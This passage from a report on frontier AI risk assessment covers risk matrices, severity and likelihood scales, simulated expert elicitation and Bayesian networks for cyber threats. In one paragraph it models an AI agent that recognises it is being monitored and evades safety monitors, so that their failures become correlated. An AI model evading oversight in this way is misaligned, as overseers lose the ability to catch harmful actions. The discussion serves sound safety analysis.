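Nine scenarios with several factors and capability levels require thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can supply, so the published cyber results come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five invented professional profiles, including a specialist who imitates attackers for large companies and cares about what works in practice.

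The model works through two stages for each profile. First, it breaks a benchmark task into steps and describes what else an AI system that could solve the task could probably do. It then receives the attack scenario and the baseline, sets the lowest and highest plausible values, weighs the arguments, checks whether the result makes sense, and gives a final figure with its reasons. The instructions include the warning "Historically you have been overconfident." There is only one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve them in early trials.

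For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine human ones. The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and 15% at most, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk equation multiplies these quantities, if two of them are each 70% lower, the total is 9% of what it would have been. This helps explain why the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than 10 times as large.

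The simulated experts also agreed more with one another, and their uncertainty did not grow steadily with AI capability as the humans' did. They sometimes predicted less risk from a system that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans were more consistent on this point, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers.

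In separate tests, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates changed sensibly when they made the attacker stronger or the defender weaker. The estimates also closely tracked those of one of the two groups from the Cybench workshop. This suggests that the model can reproduce a reasonable line of argument, but the other group also had an argument, and nobody knows which group was right.

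Using a language model to estimate how much language models help criminals is somewhat circular. If the model's estimates of what such systems can do are wrong, the same error will affect every scenario. Its training data may also include the reports that supplied the baseline, so its agreement with them would not be independent confirmation. A provider that used its own model would have a further problem, because the estimate of the system's risk would come partly from that system or a closely related one.

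Giving the model five profiles does little to solve this. If *n* experts each have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If five people's estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for five versions of one model, the average will typically be off by about 9.2 points. The narrow spread among the simulated experts may therefore be due more to their coming from the same model than to certainty about the answer.

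The case for using them anyway is that there would often be no estimate otherwise. They can easily be run again whenever a new model appears, and they give a reason for every number, which a human can dispute. In the cyber study, one expert reviewed all their estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. The falsification check suggests that such a reviewer can catch gross errors, but a figure too low by a factor of three may look reasonable when nobody knows the true number of groups.

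Human review would work better if the reviewer wrote down estimates for a random sample of factors before seeing the model's answers, which would avoid anchoring. Human experts have limited time, so they should review the quantities first, because simulated and human experts differed most on these and an error in them directly changes the total.

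## Expressing the level of risk: scores, matrices, probability distributions and tiers

Whether the numbers come from tests or from experts, an analyst has to turn them into a statement that somebody can act on. Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, signatories may express their estimate of each systemic risk as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

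- A qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical".
- A qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".
- A quantitative matrix, such as "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage".

The Code also allows "semi-quantitative" estimates but gives no example of one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses the term for ranges of numbers, which would make the third example semi-quantitative. The format of an estimate is therefore a safer guide than its label.

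The measure lets signatories choose the format of their risk estimate, but they must use state-of-the-art methods to produce it, even if the result is a single word.

### One risk in five formats

In the water utility example, the probability of an outage in a year was 0.06, made up of 0.05 for an outage of about a day, 0.009 for a week and 0.001 for a month. Suppose these outages would cost €5m, €50m and €1bn respectively. The month-long outage would cost so much because residents and businesses would have to move out.

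| Format | Estimate | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | Moderate | Whether the harm is likely and small or unlikely and large |
| Qualitative matrix | Unlikely, high impact | What the analyst means by "unlikely" and "high" |
| Quantitative matrix | 1–10% a year, €1m–€1bn | That the largest loss is 50 times less likely than the smallest |
| Expected value | €1.7m a year | That most years bring no loss and a rare one brings €1bn |
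| Probability distribution | 94% no loss, 5% €5m, 0.9% €50m, 0.1% €1bn | How good the evidence is for each figure |

An analyst can work out all the other rows from the distribution, but can't recover the distribution from the word "moderate". People also interpret these words differently. If one manager takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and another 1%, they may agree on the rating even though their probability estimates differ by a factor of 20.

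### Deaths, money and rights

Severity has to be measured in some unit, and every unit leaves something out. Deaths are fairly easy to count, but contaminated water that makes 5,000 people ill and kills nobody would score zero. A monetary measure can include illness, damage and lost business, but a loss of €10,000 could ruin a family and barely affect a bank.

Infringements of rights have no natural unit of measurement. Suppose one AI system wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits for a month and another leads the police to detain 100 innocent people for a year. The first case is 100 times as serious if we count the people affected, and about eight times as serious if we count the total days they spend without benefits or in detention. Many people would still think the detentions worse, for reasons that neither count measures.

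Wisakanto and colleagues try to put different harms on one scale of six severity levels. The table gives the lower limits for three of their measures, as published.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10m | 300 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200m | 6,000 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7bn | 200,000 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40bn | 12 million |
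| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35tn | 15,000 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400tn | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

The gaps between levels widen from a factor of 20 at the bottom to more than 140 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society and grow from a local incident into a global one.

Any such table implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. At four of the six levels, one death is equivalent to $10m of damage. At level 4 the rate drops to $1m, probably because the limit should be $400bn. With that correction, a loss of $100bn would move from level 4 to level 3. The unemployment figure at level 5 also looks like a mistake, since it is lower than the one at level 4. At level 6, a rate of $10m per death would give $5,000tn, far more than all the wealth in the world, so the rate cannot stay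 constant up to the top of the scale.

Other thresholds imply different exchange rates between deaths and dollars. Jackson and colleagues report that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1bn of damage. That works out at $20m a death. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used a threshold of 100 deaths or $1bn, which implies $10m a death. Anyone who uses such a threshold to compare harms is relying on a price for a life, even though the legislators and reviewers may not have meant to set one.

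The severity table also has no row for fundamental rights, although risks to them are one of the five types in the Code. Adding a row would require someone to decide how many wrongful detentions equal a death. Some existing rules avoid a single scale by treating certain people differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. When a systemic risk involves several kinds of harm, it is usually better to report deaths, financial losses and rights violations separately and let the decision-maker weigh them openly.

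### Bands that span orders of magnitude

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands for probability as well, because nobody knows enough to give an exact figure for an unprecedented event. Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities of one in 10 or higher over the assessment period, such as one year or five. The lower limit falls by a factor of 10 with each level, reaching one in 100 million at level 1.

To find the right band, assessors multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps. The simplest version for misuse is:

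P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose assessors are considering an attack that would kill about 1,000 people. They give the model a 0.5 chance of having the necessary capability, a 0.2 chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and a 0.03 chance that the misuse causes the deaths. The product is 0.003, or about one in 330, which falls in likelihood level 6. A thousand deaths fall in severity level 3. The assessors then look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, in a matrix:

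| Likelihood level | Lowest probability | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
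| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The attack has a risk level of 5. If tests later prove that the model has the capability, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability doubles to 0.006, but the risk level stays at 5. This tolerance is useful when an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Near a boundary, though, even a small change in probability can change the level, since 0.009 gives level 5 and 0.011 gives level 6.

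There is also a likelihood level 0, for events with a probability below one in a trillion, which always has a risk level of 0. An event with a probability of one in a billion falls into a gap, since it is too unlikely for level 1 and too likely for level 0. The choice between the two matters a great deal for severe harms, because in the most severe column level 1 gives a risk level of 6 instead of 0.

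When several scenarios arise from the same group of system features, the summary shows only the highest risk level. Similarly, if team members still disagree about an estimate after discussing it, they keep the highest one. Both rules prevent averaging from hiding a severe scenario, but the summary shows the same result for 10 scenarios at level 5 as for one. To tell these cases apart, readers need a separate table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

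### How a matrix can rank two risks wrongly

Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has a probability boundary at 10% and a severity band from €100m to €1bn. A 9% chance of losing €900m and an 11% chance of losing €110m fall in the same severity band, but the first risk gets the lower rating because its probability is below the boundary. Its expected loss is €81m, almost seven times the second risk's €12.1m.

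The matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues allows bigger reversals because its bands are wider. A 0.9% chance of three million deaths (27,000 expected deaths) has a risk level of 6, while a 12% chance of 800 deaths (96 expected deaths) has a risk level of 7. Risks with the same level can differ even more, since level 7 covers risks from 70 expected deaths to almost five million.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyses these faults mathematically. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Two people may give the same risk opposite ratings because they must judge for themselves which category an uncertain consequence belongs to. Cox also argues that the categories cannot show an organisation how to divide its safety budget, partly because a rating contains no information about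 what a safeguard costs or how much risk it would remove. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix based on an American military standard reverses the order of two environmental hazards.

Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose probability falls as their severity rises, meaning that it ranks them less accurately than a random ranking would. Suppose, for example, that a matrix divides probability at 50% and severity at €50m, and rates a risk "medium" if it is above one boundary and "low" if it is below both.

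| Risk | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of €15m | Medium | €9m |
| 40% chance of €35m | Low | €14m |
| 20% chance of €55m | Medium | €11m |

The low risk has the largest expected loss. In all three rows the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75, and in any set of risks with this property, every "low" risk has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one. Choosing between a low and a medium risk at random would therefore work better than following the labels. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common, because many situations combine frequent small harms with rare large ones. AI risk is likely to fit the pattern, since its harms range from everyday fraud to an epidemic.

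Defenders of matrices mostly value them for other reasons. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent and summarises complicated information, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading results. Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, not a ban. He also points out that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions in practice, so we cannot infer from a mathematical flaw how often it leads people to make mistakes.

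A matrix can still separate the extremes. Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues easily meets this requirement when risk is measured in expected deaths. The smallest risk at level 9 has 350,000 expected deaths, and the largest at level 0 has less than 0.01. The matrix is therefore a reasonable way to sort a long list of scenarios into those that need urgent work and those that can wait. An analyst comparing a level 6 risk with a level 7 risk should go back to the underlying estimates, which Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record along with their reasons.

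### Rare outcomes and the exceedance curve

Expected loss, which the examples above treat as the correct measure, also has weaknesses. In the water utility case, the month-long outage accounts for €1m of the expected €1.7m a year, even though its probability is only one in 1,000. That probability is the number with the least evidence behind it, and if the true probability is three in 1,000, the expected loss rises to €3.7m a year.

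Past losses are a poor check on the risk estimate, because a 10-year record has a 99% chance of containing no month-long outage. The average loss in such records would be only about €0.7m a year.

Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies here too. Suppose the utility faces a second risk, a billing fraud with a 17% yearly chance of costing €10m. Its expected loss is also €1.7m a year. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, or exceedance curve, shows how the yearly probabilities of the two risks differ.

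| Loss of at least | Attack on the water supply | Billing fraud |
|---|---|---|
| €5m | 6% | 17% |
| €10m | 1% | 17% |
| €50m | 1% | 0% |
| €1bn | 0.1% | 0% |

If the utility has reserves of €100m, it can survive the fraud every time, but the attack has a one in 1,000 chance of bankrupting it each year. No single figure could show both that the fraud is the greater problem for this year's budget and that the attack is the greater threat to the utility's survival.

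Published AI risk estimates rarely include a full curve. Murray and colleagues design their method to support claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y" in yearly damage, each of which gives one point on such a curve. The ransomware estimates give a 5% chance of losing more than $1.7bn a year with the AI of late 2025, and a 5% chance of losing more than $2.9bn a year at saturation. A few more points for each level of AI would show whether greater capability mainly raises losses in ordinary years or makes the worst years worse.

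A risk curve is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and the estimates for the largest losses usually rest on expert judgement alone. But it lets a regulator set different probability limits for different sizes of harm, such as 5% for losses above €10m and 0.01% for losses above €1bn.

### From a level to a decision

Under Measure 4.1, signatories decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. For each systemic risk, they define tiers based on the model's capabilities. They may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For risks outside the four that the Code specifies, signatories may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This could help with a risk to fundamental rights that depends more on who uses the model than on what it can do.

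A signatory could therefore estimate a probability and a severity under Measure 3.4 and still base its tiers entirely on capability. It must take the analysis into account and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but it does not have to put a number on acceptable risk. That explanation matters because the same model can pose very different risks in different settings. In the water utility example, the model produced anything from 0.006 to 6 outages a year depending on its setting, and a tier based on capability alone would not reflect that difference.

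Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

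A limit of this kind for AI would need a unit, such as risk per conversation or per model per year, as well as a number. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation would mean one catastrophe a day on average. A limit per model per year would avoid this, but 20 companies could each run one model at the limit and together create 20 times the risk.

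*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends combining the two approaches. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to work out which capabilities would exceed that limit, and finally bases its everyday decisions mainly on those capabilities, which are easier to measure. Applied to the water utility, the steps might look like this:

1. Set the risk threshold at 0.03 outages a year.
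2. Write the expected outages as 20 groups × 0.1 past the safeguards × the share finding a flaw × 0.05 causing an outage, which is 0.1 × the share finding a flaw.
3. Solve for the share. The model reaches the limit when 30% of attempts find a flaw, so the capability tier begins at 30%.

If better safeguards halve the share of groups that get past them, the same threshold allows a model that finds flaws in 60% of attempts. If the utility's defences weaken, so that half of all flaws lead to an outage, the tier has to begin at 3%. A company that never repeats the calculation will keep a tier that no longer matches the risk it was supposed to limit. (Thresholds based on computing power, such as the one in the AI Act, have a different purpose. They are an early filter that identifies which models need closer examination.)

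The safety margin that the Code requires can make a tier apply before a model's measured score reaches it. Suppose the model finds a flaw in 24% of attempts, which is below the 30% tier. If earlier tests of similar models were 5 percentage points too low, and new tools are likely to add 4 points within a year, the signatory should plan for 33% and act as if the model had already reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. A signatory with a poor record of predicting its models' abilities should therefore use a larger margin.

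Under Measure 4.2, signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. Their frameworks must estimate when a model will pass the highest tier that any of their models has reached. These estimates may be ranges or probability distributions. This is one of the few places where the Code encourages signatories to make forecasts that outsiders could later check.

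### The dispute over numbers

Researchers disagree about how far such decisions should depend on numerical estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers because they allow people to compare AI with better-understood dangers, regulators to enforce a limit, and experts who disagree to find the step on which they differ. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If an analyst using a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by 10 and yearly losses hardly change, the analyst has made a mistake and can look for it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any result. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize company thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which correctly identify a concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

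Critics reply that precise figures can give a false impression of knowledge. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to tell one very low probability from another, and that there is little evidence against which to check estimates of events that have never happened. The argument that precise figures can be proved wrong is also much weaker for these events. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly probability of an AI-enabled epidemic at one in 1,000. The chance of 10 years without such an epidemic is 99% if the analyst is right and still 90% if the true figure is one in 100, so a decade without one would hardly help to show which figure is correct. By contrast, fraud and ordinary cybercrime happen often enough for a tenfold error to show up within a few years.

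Supporters of numerical estimates can answer that words do not remove the uncertainty. An analyst who calls an epidemic "very unlikely" has judged its probability without giving the reader the figure. Publishing a range or band with the assumptions behind it is a better remedy for false precision than using words, although it doesn't make the estimate any easier to test.

Another concern is that a threshold gives a company an incentive to produce an estimate just below it, which the company can then present as permission to release its model even if the calculation is doubtful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists this incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds. In the water utility example, changing the number of groups from 20 to 15 and the share of flaws that cause an outage from one in 20 to one in 30 would cut the estimate from 0.06 to 0.03, and both changes would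 be hard to disprove.

But companies can manipulate qualitative ratings too, and more easily, because a rating of "moderate" has no inputs for an outsider to question. A threshold set in advance is also harder to relax once the company has seen the result. These are good reasons to publish the calculation, but not to base the decision on it alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them until estimates become more reliable. It also describes regulators as the most legitimate body to set thresholds, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much to spend on safety and choosing how to treat uncertainty. A company that profits from the release is badly placed to make those choices for everyone else.

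The lack of a reliable number is not a reason to treat a risk as low. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues note that for a global catastrophe, even a probability far below 1% can mean large expected harm, so the exact figure may not change the decision.

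An analyst can apply the same reasoning to any threshold by comparing it with the whole range of an estimate. If the limit is 0.05 outages a year and the range runs from 0.001 to 0.01, the risk is acceptable even if the best guess is several times too low. If the range runs from 0.005 to 0.2, the risk may exceed the limit even though the best guess of 0.03 is below it, so the company should add safeguards or gather better evidence before it releases the model.

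## Dependence, missing scenarios and the validation of risk models

Comparing a threshold with the whole range of an estimate helps only if the range is wide enough. It may be far too narrow if the analyst treats related steps as independent, leaves out scenarios or relies on a model that nobody has checked.

### Uncertainty about facts and chance variation

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about a fact, such as how often a type of fraud succeeds on average. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that would remain even if the analyst knew that average.

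Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraud attempts a year and each succeeds with a probability of 0.01. The expected number of successes is 10, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 3. If the analyst instead doesn't know the probability and thinks 0.005 and 0.015 are equally likely, the expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation nearly doubles to about 6. Better data could remove the extra variation but not the original standard deviation of about 3.

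Monte Carlo simulation can carry both kinds through a model:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain fact, here either 0.005 or 0.015.
2. Simulate a year with that value, letting chance decide whether each attempt succeeds, and record the number of successes.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.

An analyst who records the expected number of successes instead of simulating the year captures only the uncertainty about facts. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues likewise describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage. They therefore give a 5% chance that average yearly ransomware losses exceed $1.7bn, and the losses in a single year could vary more.

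How much chance matters depends on the risk. The ransomware baseline has about 128 successful attacks a year, and chance would typically change that number by only 9% or so. The water utility has an expected 0.06 outages a year, so it will usually have none, and occasionally one, however well the analyst knows the average. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling rare, extreme losses separately when estimating the damage per attack.

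### What assuming independence does

Consider an attack with four steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. But suppose the AI that the attacker uses is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance at every step, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the probability for the whole attack is now:

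0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.206

This is more than three times the first answer, although every step has the same average as before. The strong AI accounts for nearly all the successes.

An analyst can get the same result by updating after each step. Success at the first step raises the probability that the AI is strong from 0.5 to 0.8, so the second step has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of success. The chances for the third and fourth steps are 0.765 and 0.791, and the product 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 × 0.791 is again about 0.206. An expert who gives the fourth step a 0.5 chance has not accounted for the earlier successes. The multiple-stage objection to Carlsmith's estimate is based on the same difficulty.

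Murray and colleagues ask their experts to estimate the probability that each step succeeds, assuming that the previous step has succeeded and the AI has a given benchmark score. Fixing the score removes some of the dependence between steps because every step then involves an AI of similar ability, but an attacker's skill or a careless victim can still affect several steps at once. The experts also need to understand that an attacker who has completed the previous step has completed all the earlier ones. In the four-step example, experts who took account of only the previous success would give 0.68 for each of the last three steps, and the probability of completing all four would come out at 0.157.

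In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They criticise most current risk models for assuming that their inputs are independent, which they consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Each link may also need a number so uncertain that including it would not improve the model. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a reason to use fewer inputs.

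The same mistake can make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it is. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action one time in 1,000. Now suppose that in 5% of cases an AI agent recognises that it is being monitored and has a 90% chance of evading each monitor. In the other cases each monitor misses about 5.8%, which keeps its average at 10%. All three now miss 3.7% of harmful actions, about 37 times as many. Testing each monitor separately would show only the 10% average.

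Assuming independence can also make an analyst too pessimistic. If a safety case needs 10 claims to be true and each has a probability of 0.95, independence gives a probability of only 0.60 that all of them are true. If the claims are true or false together, the probability is 0.95. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method partly shares the difficulty of reaching high confidence through many separate claims, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation make it possible. However, if the analyst draws related values as though they were independent, running more simulations will make the result more precise without correcting the error.

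### Representing dependence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each variable to those it affects. Each node has a table of the probabilities of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. In the four-step example, one node represents the AI's ability, with an arrow to each step.

| AI's ability | Probability of this ability | Probability that each step succeeds | Probability that all four succeed |
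|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4096 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

Once the analyst knows which AI the attacker has, the steps are independent in this network. Their dependence comes entirely from not knowing.

The network can also incorporate new evidence. Suppose a strong AI passes a test 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the AI passes, the probability that it is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.206 to about 0.308. If the AI fails, the probability of a successful attack falls to about 0.053.

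An analyst can also reason backwards from an incident. If the attack has succeeded, the probability that the AI was strong is more than 99%. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues are also Bayesian networks, but they don't contain enough probabilities for every calculation of this kind. An analyst can use them to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not the chance that one step succeeded given that another did.

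### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network to monitor how close an AI model is to an intolerable level of risk. They start with a threshold stated in words, such as AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They divide it into variables, give each variable a few possible states and connect the variables that influence one another. The final node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability. A regulator could then require an audit if, for example, the probability of "intolerable" rose above 5%.

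Their illustration is a small network about phishing. Some of its nodes describe the attack, including how well the AI writes, and others describe defences such as email filters. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Research they cite shows why the network needs both kinds of node. In a 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

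At these rates, 1,000 unfiltered messages would lead to 120 clicks for ordinary phishing and 540 for phishing with AI. With the filter, only about 28 of the AI messages would arrive, and about 15 would lead to a click. This estimate assumes that messages that get past the filter are no more convincing to people than those it blocks. If the same qualities help a message pass the filter and convince people, the number of clicks could be almost twice as high. The rates are also too old to describe current models.

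Jackson and colleagues suggest combining expert opinion with data by giving each opinion a weight equal to a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects 20% of employees to click and is confident enough for the estimate to count as 50 observations. If 60 of 200 employees then click in a trial, the combined estimate is (10 + 60) / 250 = 28%. If the expert's estimate counted as 800 observations, the combined estimate would be 22%. A larger weight makes the network respond more slowly to new evidence, and an overconfident expert can make it much too slow.

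Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. Their objection to Monte Carlo simulation is less convincing, because Murray and colleagues run such simulations on Bayesian networks and take many of the inputs from experts. Both approaches depend on the same scarce evidence. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may be too little data to complete a complex network. They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products.

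The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues identifies two structural limits. The first is that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. Better filters lead criminals to change their messages, which leads companies to improve their filters again, but a path of arrows in the network can never return to a node it has left. An analyst can represent this loop by copying each node for every month, so that January's filters affect February's messages and those affect March's filters. A year then needs 12 copies of each node and many more estimates.

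The second limit is the size of the tables, which can grow exponentially. A node that depends on three others, each with four possible states, needs a table with 4³ = 64 rows. If it depends on five such nodes, the table needs 1,024 rows, and with 10 it needs more than a million. No group of experts could fill in a table that large. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that address a few important thresholds. Even these will need regular review of both their structure and their numbers, since a new kind of attack may require a new node.

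### Scenarios left out

A network or a set of trees covers only the scenarios the analyst chose. If the estimates are sound and do not overlap, their sum is a lower bound on the total risk, because missing scenarios can only add to it. Suppose society accepts up to $100m of yearly damage from a model. If the chosen scenarios add up to $120m, the risk is too high, whatever is missing. If they add up to $60m, the total could still be above the limit, so the analyst has not shown that the model is safe.

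Workshop participants noted that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that such estimates can help identify the main pathways and compare safeguards, but that setting thresholds or showing safety requires an upper bound or a worst case. There is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, and for loss of control there are no past events that could reveal missing scenarios.

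A ranking of safeguards can remain correct even when the analysis omits some scenarios. If safeguard A prevents $8m of damage in the chosen scenarios and safeguard B prevents $5m, B is the better choice only if it prevents over $3m more than A in the missing ones. The analyst can ask whether any plausible scenario would make that much difference. For example, if A stops only voice imitation and B stops fraudulent payments however the criminals arrange them, a new method of deception could easily reverse the ranking.

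Overlap between scenarios causes the opposite problem. One of the nine cyber scenarios concerns criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Most of the harm comes later, when buyers use the passwords in other attacks, and Murray and colleagues estimated this part only roughly. An analyst who added the estimated losses from this scenario to those from another in which criminals buy passwords could count some losses twice, and the sum would no longer be a reliable lower bound. Murray and colleagues suggest connecting such models in future, so that the output of one becomes an input to the next.

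They also explain that complete coverage is hard to achieve because they often had to narrow a model's scenario to make the model more accurate. A company that wanted to know how a release would affect total cyber risk would therefore need many more models. Records of past losses can show roughly how much of the known risk is missing. If the chosen scenarios account for 60% of recorded losses and their estimates sum to $60m, dividing by 0.6 gives a total of $100m. This is still not an upper bound, because the records don't include kinds of attack that AI has yet to make possible.

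### Attackers, defenders and models that change

Most risk models describe a typical attack on a typical defence at one point in time. Real attackers change their methods when defences improve, sometimes in the middle of an attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to lock its victims' files and steal their data, but now increasingly only steals the data. If other groups made the same change, a model that counts only groups that do both would show risk falling even if losses stayed the same.

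The payment fraud example shows how much timing can matter. With AI, criminals cause damage at a rate of $35.6m a year, and better bank checks halve this to $17.8m. If the banks take six months to introduce the checks, the damage for the year is $26.7m. If the criminals then find a way round the checks after three months, it is about $31.2m. A static model can give only $35.6m or $17.8m, so it would be wrong in both cases.

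Analysts can add such reactions to a model, but every reaction requires more estimates. They can also use agent-based modelling, which simulates many attackers and defenders who respond to one another. The simplest alternative is to keep the model static and revise it often. Workshop participants doubted whether the people who build risk models and test AI systems have the resources to keep up.

Participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result could each justify an update. To notice such changes, analysts need a list of the risk model's assumptions, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it. In the fraud example, one assumption would be that banks take six months to respond, and if even one large bank responded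 faster, analysts would have reason to check it.

### Checking a model of events that have not happened

Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. In a backtest, they give the model only the information available at some earlier date and see how well it predicts the following years. Insurers can test flood models this way because they have long records of floods. Nobody can do the same for an AI-enabled catastrophe, and waiting until it is possible would defeat the purpose of the model.

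Cybercrime is a more promising subject, but workshop participants pointed out that sources differ widely on how much damage it causes, and Jackson and colleagues do not report a completed backtest. The nine cyber models are also hard to test because they estimate the damage if every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI, while real criminals adopt it gradually. In the fraud example, if only 40% of the increase from $10m to $35.6m had happened so far, the correct prediction for this year would be about $20m.

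The other difficulty is that the ranges are wide. The ransomware estimate for late 2025 runs from $9m to $1.7bn a year, so almost any plausible result would be consistent with it and would be little evidence that the model is accurate. An analyst could set a stricter test by predicting something narrower, such as which stage of an attack will be the first to succeed more often.

Without outcomes to compare, analysts can still use a sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs matter, changing one at a time and observing how far the result moves. The table shows this for the water utility, where the original estimate was 0.06 outages a year. The range for finding a flaw comes from the small test of 10 attempts, and the other ranges are invented.

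| Input | Plausible range | Expected outages per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 5 to 40 | 0.015 to 0.12 |
| Share past safeguards | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Share finding a flaw | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.031 to 0.083 |
| Share of flaws causing an outage | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.012 to 0.6 |

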